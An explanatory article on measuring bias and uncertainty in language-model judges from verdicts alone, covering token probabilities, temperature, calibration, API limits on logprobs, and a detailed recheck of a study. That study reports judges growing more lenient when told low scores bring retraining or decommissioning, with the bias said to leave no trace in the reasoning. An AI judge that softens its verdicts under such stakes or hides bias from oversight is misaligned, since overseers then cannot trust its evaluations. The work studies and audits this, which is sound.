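# Measuring uncertainty and bias in language-model judges when only their verdicts are visible

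## What a language-model judge returns and what its interface withholds

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates text, usually text that another language model wrote. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot, filter unsafe replies and grade open-ended answers that have no answer key. A judge usually returns a sentence or two ending in a decision, called the verdict. The model computes how probable each possible next word is as it writes, but most commercial interfaces return only the words.

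The missing probabilities matter most to people who study bias. Judges react to things that should not affect their verdicts, such as the order of two answers, their length, or a remark that most people prefer one of them. Such a remark could lower the probability of a verdict from 95% to 60% without changing the verdict. A researcher who records only verdicts would conclude that the remark had no effect.

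### How a judge is asked

In single-answer grading, the judge reads one output and labels it, for instance as SAFE or UNSAFE for a reply about household chemicals. In scoring, the judge also reads one output but gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

A pairwise prompt might read: "Here are a question and two answers. Decide which answer is more accurate and helpful. Ignore their order and length. Explain in one sentence, then end with A or B." If the question is why the sky is blue, the reply could be: "Answer A correctly names the scattering of sunlight in the air, while B credits reflection from the sea. A." Prompts in real studies are similar. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used an instruction from CALM, an earlier bias benchmark.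 They told seven language models to compare answers on six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and to disregard the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. The models replied with a short explanation and then a verdict.

### From scores to a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Raschka (2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is" as an example. Software converts the text into five token numbers, and the model computes a score for every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In ten thousand draws, "Berlin" would come up most of the time, though not necessarily every time.

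For a judge, the draw that produces the verdict is the one of interest. Suppose that at this point SAFE has a score of 2, UNSAFE has a score of 1 and every other token is negligible. The standard conversion is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user or the provider sets. At $T=1$ SAFE gets a probability of 0.73 and UNSAFE 0.27. These are token probabilities. Interfaces that return them give the natural logarithm, the "logprob", which for SAFE is −0.31. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises SAFE to 0.88, and raising it to 2 brings SAFE down to 0.62. In the words of *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want*, lower values "make the frontrunner dominate".

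At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest probability. The judge answers SAFE whether that token had a probability of 0.99 or 0.51, so a verdict that never changes at temperature zero is no evidence of confidence.

A related setting, top-p, also hides minority verdicts. It keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and a judge gives SAFE a probability of 0.95, repeated queries will never return UNSAFE. Users cannot always change this setting. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that OpenAI's interface used to reject any top-p value other than 0.98 for its GPT-5 models.

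Most judges write an explanation before the verdict, and the explanation changes the verdict's token probability. That probability is therefore conditional on the one explanation the judge wrote. The verdict probability is the chance that the judge ends with SAFE across all the explanations it might have written.

### Why temperature zero is not repeatable

A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the highest-scoring token and so should give the same reply. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic states that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

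The usual explanation for different verdicts on identical calls is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of a sum: in double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so token scores differ very slightly from call to call. These differences are harmless when one token scores clearly higher than the rest, but when two are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen, and all later text builds on that token. A judge that writes a hundred words before its verdict encounters many such near-ties. Providers may also change the software or the model without changing the model's name.

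Watermarking might instead make repeated verdicts agree too often. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes using a secret key and the few preceding words, in place of an ordinary random number generator, to settle low-stakes word choices. Read literally, that could make two calls with the same prompt more alike than independent draws would be. The article does not discuss repeated calls, so this is only a possibility to test. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the watermarked models as of 3 November.

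Whatever the cause, anyone who wants to measure the effect of a cue has to know first how much the output changes for no reason at all. This is the noise floor: how much a judge's output changes when somebody sends the identical prompt again. If a claimed majority changes 6 verdicts in 100 and plain repetition changes 4, the claim has shown very little. Where probabilities are available, the noise floor can be a probability too. Lukassen and colleagues sent each of their 972 original prompts twice and took the average absolute difference,

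$$\sigma_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p'_i - p_i|$$

with $p_i$ and $p'_i$ the probability of the same answer on the first and the second sending. They count an item once for every altered prompt they made from it, so $N$ is the number of altered prompts in a test.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

Calling a judge uncertain can mean that it would often give a different verdict if asked again. The verdict probability measures this kind of uncertainty. Sending the prompt twice gives a rough check, and Lukassen and colleagues call the share of matching verdicts the consistency rate.

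Uncertainty can also mean that the verdict may well be wrong. Repeating the judgment can't show whether it is, since a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict every time and is often mistaken. Measuring correctness requires a standard from outside the judge. For part of the CALM dataset, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each question, one of them deliberately less clear and coherent. The rest came from public datasets that already marked one response in each pair as preferred. "Correct" therefore means agreement with the dataset's labels, which are open to dispute on questions of taste.

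Uncertainty has a third meaning, which applies to the whole evaluation rather than to a single verdict. Suppose a judge prefers model X to model Y on 54% of 400 questions. Another 400 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% interval runs from about 49% to 59%, which includes 50%, so the result is not enough to say that X is better. Lukassen and colleagues obtain their intervals with a bootstrap. They draw items at random from the test, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the original size, then recompute the figure. They do this 10,000 times and use the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

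With 10,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about one percentage point on either side, but the individual verdicts would not be more repeatable or more often correct. If the judge favours long answers and model X writes long answers, the larger evaluation would give a more precise estimate that still includes this bias.

### Calibration

Calibration connects a judge's probabilities to how often it is right. A judge is calibrated if, among all the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The common summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into bins by probability, takes the gap between average probability and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

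$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average probability}_b\bigr|$$

Here is an invented judge with 100 verdicts.

| Average probability | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The error is 0.065, which means the judge's probabilities differ from its record by 6.5 percentage points on average. In this case, they are always too high.

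A judge can have zero calibration error even if its probabilities don't distinguish its more reliable verdicts from its less reliable ones. The judge in the table was right 77 times in 100, so it would have had zero calibration error if it had attached 0.77 to every verdict. For this reason, researchers often also report the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. The judge in the table scores 0.169 (taking every verdict at its bin's average) and the judge that always gives 0.77 scores 0.177, so the Brier score correctly ranks the first as better.

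Measured calibration also describes a judge only on the prompts tested. Lukassen and colleagues measure it on the original prompts, before adding any cue, and find that good calibration there does not protect a judge against bias.

### What the interfaces return in late 2026

How much of this a researcher can measure depends on their level of access. A researcher who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the judge on their own hardware, read the score of every possible token, set the temperature and keep the batches fixed. They can also change what the model outputs. The company Perplexity, for example, turned Qwen3.8-27B into a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. Interfaces give less access. Some return token probabilities, typically for the tokens the model wrote and a few runners-up, while the most restrictive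 return only text.

The commercial entries below are based on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers GPT-6 and GPT-6.1.

| Judge | Token probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Model with open weights | All | Free to set |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
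| Claude Fable 5.2 | No such setting listed | No |

"Reasoning" here means text that the model generates before its reply, most of which the user never sees. In a sample GPT-5 response in Microsoft's documentation, 1,792 of the 2,919 generated tokens are hidden reasoning. OpenAI tells developers to remove logprobs, temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. For the other three models, the rule implies that logprobs are available with reasoning off. But a judge may well reach different verdicts with reasoning off, in which case the probabilities don't describe the same judge with reasoning on.

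Even when an interface officially allows logprobs, requests for them have sometimes failed. Users who tested GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got logprobs for the tokens the models wrote, but requests for two or more alternatives at each position caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and, for a time, GPT-5.4. This matters little when a judge has only two possible verdicts, because the probability of one nearly determines the probability of the other. *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes a fault that is a bigger problem for judges. A developer who wanted logprobs as a confidence signal for classification labels got nine from GPT-5.1 for a plain reply, but none when the reply had to follow a fixed JSON format. Many evaluation pipelines require such a format so that software can read the verdict. The older GPT-4.1 returned logprobs even in that format.

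Anthropic has restricted more of the controls. Its *Model deprecations* records that the interface version of 21 October 2026 removed temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens). Earlier versions of the interface accept only the default values on Claude 4.7 and later models. Users cannot switch off reasoning on Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning from its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Researchers could previously make the next token the verdict by writing the opening of the model's reply themselves, such as "The best answer is (", an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, but Fable 5.2 rejects such requests with an error.

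OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, accepts a temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it without returning an error, so researchers may not know that the setting has no effect. If a study used Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter and reports "temperature 0", the model did not run at that temperature.

The evidence on Google's models is thin. Google's programming library has a setting for logprobs, but the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* records that a user who switched it on for Gemini 2.0 Flash got the reply "Logprobs is not supported for the current model". That model is now old, so the report is weak evidence about current Gemini models. A single test request is the quickest way to find out whether one returns logprobs. This is also true of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI warns in *Create chat completion* that support for a setting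 can differ from model to model.

OpenAI states its rule but doesn't explain why it withholds these numbers. One user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspects that the company dropped the feature because it was already altering the returned probabilities to hide information about special tokens, but this is a customer's guess. Anthropic comes closer to an explanation, though only for temperature, when it says that it occasionally retires settings that "no longer apply to current models".

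## The difference between a changed verdict and a changed confidence

Suppose a developer adds a sentence to a safety judge's prompt saying that models with low scores will be shut down. The judge might then label fewer replies UNSAFE, or it might keep all its verdicts but have less confidence in some of them. The number of changed verdicts is a poor guide to the change in confidence, as a little arithmetic shows.

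The added sentence is a cue, meaning a change to the prompt or the answer that should not affect the verdict. To measure its effect, one runs the judge on $N$ items without the cue and again with it. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the verdict on item $i$ is UNSAFE and 0 if it is SAFE, and let $\hat v_i$ be the same for the run with the cue. The verdict shift, in percentage points, is

$$\Delta V = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat v_i - v_i)$$

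Now let $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$ be the verdict probabilities of UNSAFE without and with the cue. The confidence shift on an item is $\hat p_i - p_i$, and its mean over the test is

$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - p_i)$$

Both measures are negative when the cue makes the judge more lenient. The probability always refers to the same verdict, here UNSAFE, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 is a negative shift even though the judge becomes surer of its actual answer, SAFE. Lukassen and colleagues use the same mean for pairwise comparisons, where they track the probability of the answer the cue targets. They compare it with the noise floor, which differs a lot between models. When the same prompt was repeated, probabilities moved by an average of 0.003 for the median typed decision model and about 0.10 for one called Solar Decide.

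Both formulas give net figures. If a cue flips ten verdicts from UNSAFE to SAFE and ten others from SAFE to UNSAFE, the verdict shift is zero. (A flip is a verdict on one item that differs between two runs or two conditions.)

### A verdict as a threshold

The simplest judge to analyse has two possible verdicts, answers at once and runs at temperature zero. It always picks the more probable verdict, so

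$$v_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_i > \tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a yes-or-no verdict as a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it.

For many real judges, the rule is only approximate. If a judge writes an explanation first, the threshold applies to the token probability after the explanation, not to the verdict probability. The rule can also fail when a verdict has more than one spelling. If SAFE has a probability of 0.40, UNSAFE 0.35 and Unsafe 0.25, the judge writes SAFE, although the two spellings of the opposite verdict have a combined probability of 0.60.

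Here are five invented items. The cue lowers the probability of UNSAFE on every one.

| Item | UNSAFE before | UNSAFE after | Confidence shift | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | −0.18 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 | UNSAFE | SAFE |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | SAFE | SAFE |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | SAFE | SAFE |

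The mean confidence shift is −0.106. The share of UNSAFE verdicts falls from three in five to two in five, a verdict shift of −20 points, because the verdict on item 3 changes. Item 2 has the largest confidence shift, but its verdict stays the same.

If we replace item 3 with one whose probability falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the mean confidence shift is still −0.106, but the verdict shift becomes zero. Someone who saw only the verdicts would report a large bias in the first case and none in the second, even though the cue was equally strong in both.

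The result depends on the number of near-tie items, those with a verdict probability close to one half. If a cue lowers every probability by the same amount $\delta$, the items that flip are exactly those that started just above the threshold:

$$\Delta V = -100 \times \text{share of items with } \tfrac12 < p_i \le \tfrac12 + \delta$$

Suppose a judge's probability of giving a positive verdict drops by 0.10 on every item in a 400-item test. The verdict changes only on items whose probability was less than 0.10 above the cutoff. If 40 items were in that band, the share of positive verdicts falls by 10 percentage points, but if only four were, it falls by 1 point. The change in verdicts matches the change in probability when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the items then lies in the band.

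Judges' probabilities don't seem to be spread evenly. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, ten times each at temperature 1. The models answered first in a fresh conversation and then after a series of earlier verdicts. In 6,203 of the 7,079 comparisons that Temkit sorted by uncertainty, all the readable answers from the fresh conversations agreed. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a probability, but most of these items were probably far from a tie. If so, verdicts at temperature zero would usually understate the effect of a moderate cue.

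### Evidence that flips cluster near the threshold

In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this model. They gave vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images and inserted unrelated Wikipedia passages. They measured the margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", which is zero when the two answers are equally likely. When these are the only two answers, the margin equals the log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

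Plotted against each other, the margins with and without the passage fell roughly on a straight line:

$$m_{\text{with}} \approx a\,m_{\text{without}} + b$$

The slope $a$ was below 1, so the passage pulled confident answers of both kinds towards a tie, and the intercept $b$ was negative, which pushed all answers towards "no". On the POPE benchmark, which asks whether an object appears in a picture, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. A "yes" therefore had to start with a margin above $1.05/0.55 = 1.91$, or a probability of 0.87, to remain a "yes" after the passage. One that started at 0.98 would drop to about 0.75 and remain a "yes".

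On a broader benchmark, MME, the same model's fitted line was nearly the same, with a slope of 0.54 and an intercept of −1.08. The passages thus affected its confidence in much the same way, but they flipped 2.3% of the answers on POPE and 9.0% on MME. Some of that gap may come from the looser fit on MME, but the most likely reason is that more of the MME questions had small margins to begin with. Wang and colleagues also sorted the questions by their original margin and found the most flips among the smallest margins, in every model and benchmark they plotted.

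The line doesn't explain everything. On a third benchmark, GQA, it predicts fewer "yes" answers, but the share of "yes" rose by 2.3 points.

Typed decision models behave similarly. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip. The exceptions were an emotional tone and a citation attached to the better answer, which were strong enough to flip confident verdicts too.

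The same is true of changes that are supposed to affect the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave SAFE/UNSAFE judges a more lenient rubric. Gemini-Flash changed its verdict on 50% of the ambiguous items and 30% of the clear ones. The gap was much smaller for Claude-Haiku, at 34% and 31%.

Temkit used token probabilities from GPT-4.1 Nano to test whether verdicts flip because of small changes in confidence on items already near the threshold. On 21 code-review items, the average probability of "yes" was 0.13 in a fresh conversation and rose after earlier verdicts of either kind. The change was spread across the items, not confined to a few close calls. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, showed the same pattern. A test of these models that recorded only verdicts would therefore have detected the few items that crossed the threshold and missed the changes in probability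 on the rest.

### Sampling and temperature

A judge that samples its verdicts at temperature 1 has no fixed threshold. It returns UNSAFE on item $i$ with probability $p_i$, so the average of $v_i$ over many runs is $p_i$. The expected verdict shift is then

$$E[\Delta V] = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - p_i) = 100\,\Delta C$$

In the example with five items, this is −10.6 points whether the middle item falls from 0.55 to 0.45 or from 0.70 to 0.60. The equation also holds for a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, as long as $p_i$ is the probability of the verdict and not of a token. The equation fails if a top-p limit removes the less likely verdict.

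A single run over those five items would have a standard deviation of about 25 points around the expected value of −10.6, which makes it useless. With 500 items of the same kind, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 points. Sampling replaces a systematic error with a random one that shrinks as the test grows. With a deterministic judge, a larger test doesn't help if none of the items is near a tie, because none of the verdicts will change.

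A change in confidence is also hard to detect on a single item, because one verdict from a sampling judge cannot show whether its probability of UNSAFE was 0.95 or 0.85. Estimating such a difference takes many repeated calls.

Most judges run somewhere between these extremes, at a temperature below 1. For a judge with two options that answers at once, the effect of temperature is easy to derive. Dividing both token scores by $T$ also divides their difference by $T$, and the difference is the log-odds:

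$$\text{logit}(p_T) = \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}$$

At $T = 0.6$, a probability of 0.70 becomes about 0.80, and 0.60 becomes 0.66. The shift between them has grown from 0.10 to 0.14. At the confident end the opposite happens. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 becomes one from 0.99 to 0.95, less than half the original size. As the temperature drops, near ties contribute more and more of the verdict shift:

| Temperature | Expected verdict shift, middle item 0.55 → 0.45 | Expected verdict shift, middle item 0.70 → 0.60 |
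|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.6 | −10.6 |
| 0.6 | −11.0 | −10.5 |
| 0.2 | −11.1 | −3.9 |
| 0 | −20 | 0 |

So in this example, moderate temperatures cause few problems, but temperatures close to zero do cause them. The formula doesn't apply to a judge that writes reasoning before its verdict, because the temperature also changes the reasoning.

Temperature zero is popular because it makes judges more repeatable, but it discards information that can be useful even outside studies of bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the single most probable judgment with the probability-weighted average of all possible judgments. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

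### A study that could see only verdicts

The opening example, a warning that low scores have consequences, comes from an experiment. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when told how their scores will affect the model under evaluation. The paper's main figures also appear in the abstract listed by ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

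The material was 1,520 fixed responses to 380 prompts. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, supplied 150 of the prompts, WildGuard, a collection of adversarial prompts, another 150, and MT-Bench, a set of general questions, the other 80. Each prompt had four responses:

- a "correct" one, helpful and within policy
- an "incorrect" one, subtly harmful or misleading
- a refusal
- a "jailbroken" one, openly harmful and taken from an existing dataset

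For a question about household chemicals, the incorrect response described the dangerous reactions accurately but left out the precautions.

Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, each labelled 1,520 responses SAFE or UNSAFE under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The first two judges ran at temperature zero and the third at 0.6. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the other three added one consequence: low scores would lead to mandatory retraining, low scores would lead to permanent decommissioning, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

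Gupta and colleagues expected the threats of retraining and decommissioning to make judges lenient and the prospect of deployment to make them strict, but they found leniency under all three. In their highlighted case, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of the incorrect HarmBench responses UNSAFE at baseline and 23.3% under the deployment prompt, a verdict shift of −9.8 points. The other two judges shifted by −4.0 to −7.3 points on the same responses, depending on the prompt. Across HarmBench and WildGuard together, the reported average shift for each combination of judge and prompt was between −2.2 and −3.5 points.

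The paper's limitations section says that the confidence shift could not be computed without access to the models' scores, so changes in probability that left the verdict the same "cannot be measured". This was a limit of OpenRouter, the service used, more than of the models. All three judges have open weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run them and read the probabilities.

The gap affects how to read even the measured verdict shifts. Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 ran at temperature zero, so their shifts depend on how many responses were near ties. DeepSeek-R1 sampled its verdicts, so its expected shift equals the average change in its verdict probability at the sampling temperature. A shift of −6 points therefore measures something different for Qwen than for DeepSeek-R1, although both appear in the same column.

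Gupta and colleagues attribute the large shifts on incorrect responses to judges being least confident there. That is plausible, and the threshold model predicts it, but they did not measure confidence. A judge could have an UNSAFE rate of 38.7% either because it is unsure about every response or because it is certain about every response and finds 38.7% of them unsafe.

### Rechecking the numbers

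Gupta and colleagues' main statistical claim is that the verdict shift was zero or negative in 58 of 72 cells. Each cell is one combination of judge, response type, added prompt and dataset, with MT-Bench left out. In their appendix, however, the shift is zero or negative in only 56 cells (46 negative and 10 zero) and positive in the other 16.

Two cells make no difference to the overall test, but the recount shows a more important contrast between HarmBench and WildGuard. On HarmBench, 30 cells are negative, three are zero and three are positive. On WildGuard, 16 are negative, seven are zero and 13 are positive. Without the zeros, 16 of WildGuard's 29 cells are negative, and 29 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 16 heads 36% of the time.

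Counting zeros as leniency also biases the test towards finding it. At baseline, Qwen labelled none of the refusals in either dataset UNSAFE, so its UNSAFE rate could not fall, yet all six of those cells count in favour of leniency.

The averages don't match the appendix either. Each reported mean shift below is followed by the mean of the eight cells it is supposed to summarise.

| Judge | Retraining | Decommissioning | Deployment |
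|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.5 / −1.3 | −3.0 / −1.2 | −2.7 / −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −3.1 / −2.6 | −2.2 / −1.7 | −2.8 / −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.3 / −2.6 | −2.6 / −1.1 | −3.5 / −2.4 |

All nine recomputed means are still negative, but they range from −0.3 to −2.6 points. In five of the nine cases, the reported figure matches the HarmBench result alone, so the team may have left WildGuard out of some averages by mistake. The overall mean is −2.7 points on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard.

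"Judges become lenient" is a fair summary of the HarmBench results but not of the whole experiment, because the MT-Bench shifts go in both directions. Of the 30 MT-Bench cells, 13 are negative and 14 positive, and the added prompts made all three judges stricter towards refusals in all nine refusal cells. The largest MT-Bench shifts, −12.5 points for DeepSeek-V3 and −30.0 for DeepSeek-R1, exceed the "peak" of −9.8, though the −30.0 comes from only about ten responses.

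Gupta and colleagues also make some smaller errors. In their discussion, they attribute the fall from 33.1% to 23.3% to the threat of decommissioning, but it happened under the deployment prompt. Under decommissioning the rate was 30.8%. They also say they obtained a verdict for every judgment, but the appendix covers only 3,460 of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 judgments under the added prompts. Most of the missing judgments are from MT-Bench.

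### What the design can't separate

The team ran the baseline only once, so the experiment has no estimate of how often verdicts flip by chance. Two of the judges ran at temperature zero, which reduces random flips but doesn't eliminate them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate over repeated trials was 13.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature zero. Random flips go in both directions, so they should roughly cancel over many cells if the cells are independent.

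The cells are not independent, because three of them share each baseline. If the baseline run happened to be harsh on some group of responses, all three added prompts would look lenient on that group. Nine of the 46 negative cells come from refusals for which the judge gave only one or two UNSAFE verdicts at baseline. The apparent leniency in those nine cells rests on five verdicts in total.

Gupta and colleagues ran McNemar's test on five of the largest cells and report significant results. The test compares the number of flips in each direction, so it allows for random flips. But they chose those cells for their size, and DeepSeek-R1's two largest HarmBench shifts share a baseline. They also sent the requests in batches by judge and condition. If OpenRouter sent the baseline batch to a different provider from the others, the effect of the provider couldn't be separated from the effect of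 the prompt. Later studies use better designs, with a repeated baseline as the comparison.

A more basic problem is that the experiment has no neutral control. Each added prompt begins with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and describes the evaluation before it mentions any consequence. The baseline has nothing comparable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of any official-sounding addition. The surprising result about deployment would make sense if the addition itself had an effect, since all three prompts contain one. The team suggests instead that training has made the models tend to avoid conflict.

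Other studies show why a control is needed. Lukassen and colleagues added notes about the identity of an answer's author and found that these changed no more verdicts than a neutral note saying "software engineer". Temkit found that a balanced history of earlier verdicts shifted answers by 0.101, nearly as much as the 0.113 shift from a mostly negative history. Temkit describes this as a pull towards "no", but by the paper's formula the signs mean a pull towards "yes", and the token probabilities also shift towards "yes".

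The team also had a partial substitute for the missing probabilities. The prompt asked each judge for a score from 1 to 5 after the verdict, but the team used the score only to recover verdicts the software could not read. A change from SAFE with a 5 to SAFE with a 4 would have suggested a shift too small to change the verdict. The team already had the scores and could have compared their averages among unchanged verdicts, although a written score is not a probability.

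### The silent reasoning

The paper claims that the bias left no trace in the judge's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before its reply, and the team searched that text for signs that the judge had noticed the consequences. They report no matches in the 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias.

It is hard to believe that a search for these terms found no matches in 3,460 reasoning texts. Besides phrases such as "millions of users", the list includes "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which are ordinary words in a discussion of dangerous chemicals or illegal drugs, whether or not the judge is thinking about what will happen to another model. A working search should have produced many false positives. If just one text in 500 had contained a listed term, the chance of finding none would be about one in a thousand.

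This raises doubt about whether the software captured the reasoning text at all, though that is an inference from the published list and the team does not report it. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, the service returns reasoning in a field separate from the reply. When OpenRouter introduced this feature for DeepSeek R1 and models derived from it, developers had to request the field explicitly (*Reasoning Tokens for Thinking Models*, 2025). If the software looked for the reasoning inside the reply, it would have searched an empty text and found no matches every time. Checking the saved outputs would settle the question, as would counting how often the word "production" appears in the baseline reasoning.

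## How much bias stays hidden when the verdict does not change

Gupta and colleagues could count the verdicts that changed, but they could not measure how the bias affected a judge whose verdict stayed the same. Some newer judges return a probability with every verdict, so a shift can be measured even when the verdict does not change. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran the same bias tests on eight of these judges and on seven ordinary language-model judges. Under the strongest cues, the probability from a typical judge of the new kind moved by more than 0.10 without a change in verdict about as often as the verdict changed.

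### Typed decision models

The eight newer judges are typed decision models. The user sends the material to judge, one or more questions about it and a list of options for each question. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines these models as spreading their probability over exactly the options listed, which can change with each request. The model answers all the questions in one pass, each without using its answers to the others. Other software then uses the probabilities directly, for example to rank items or to pass doubtful ones to a second judge.

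TypeSafe introduced the category in September 2026 with a model called Jev. By November, one public catalogue offered dozens of such models, according to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026). Most are retrained language models. Five of the eight in the October study come from the Qwen family. Two of those five, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which the team also tested as an ordinary judge.

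In one of the study's prompts, a user asks an assistant how far it is from Paris. Answer A explains that an AI has no physical location, and answer B is "I am not sure how far I am from Paris." The prompt ends by claiming that 90% of people prefer B. Jev chose A in two layouts of this prompt with the same text, but gave it a probability of 0.93 in one and 0.88 in the other.

### Twelve tests

Each test takes a question with two answers, one of which the dataset rates as better, and changes one thing. Nine of the tests follow CALM. Lukassen and colleagues added two that put citations and padding on the better answer, because a bias against citations does not lead the judge to choose the worse answer when the citations are on that answer. The last test is a control that uses the neutral "software engineer" note. The researchers made 13,251 altered prompts from the 972 originals and sent each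 one once.

They also showed the better answer first in only half of the items. In CALM's released data, the better answer always comes first, so a judge that simply favours the first answer would look accurate.

A typed decision model's verdict is the option with the higher probability, so the threshold from the previous section applies exactly, except when the two probabilities are tied. In a tie, three of the eight models always return the option shown first. The team counted ties as no verdict because they would otherwise have looked like a preference for the option shown first.

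The table covers nine of the tests. The first two columns of figures are for the median model, and the last pools all eight.

| Cue | Verdicts flipped | Mean shift in probability of the answer with the cue | Unchanged verdicts whose probability moved by more than 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 29% | −0.27 | 27–32% |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 26% | −0.17 | 27–32% |
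| Answers swapped (cue: second place) | 17% | +0.05 | 27–32% |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 16% | +0.10 | 27–32% |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 16% | −0.12 | 27–32% |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 8% | +0.04 | 20% |
| Padding on the better answer | 6% | −0.06 | 21% |
| Neutral note | 5% | −0.02 | 7–9% |
| Padding on the worse answer | 1% | −0.02 | 12% |

The identity notes and a note about an assistant's favourite food had about the same effect as the neutral note. In the twelfth test, the team broke the reasoning in the better answer, so changing the verdict was the correct response.

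### What the verdicts missed

When the cue was emotional tone, swapped answers, claimed majorities or citations on the worse answer, the median model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of all prompts. (The table's last column is higher because it excludes prompts where the verdict flipped.) Someone who recorded only verdicts would have missed about half of the prompts on which these cues had a clear effect.

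Random variation explains little of these shifts, because the median noise floor was only 0.003. Solar Decide was the only judge with a floor above 0.013. Its floor was about 0.10, so many of its apparent shifts may be noise. The neutral note is a stricter comparison, because any added sentence can change a probability a little. The note shifted the probability by more than 0.10 in 7 to 9% of the unchanged verdicts. Subtracting that share leaves about 20 percentage points attributable to the strong cues.

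Some of these shifts could not have changed a verdict. When a judge already prefers an answer, claiming that a majority favors it can only increase the judge's confidence. The claims in this study always favored the worse answer, which the median model had already chosen on about three in ten of the original pairs.

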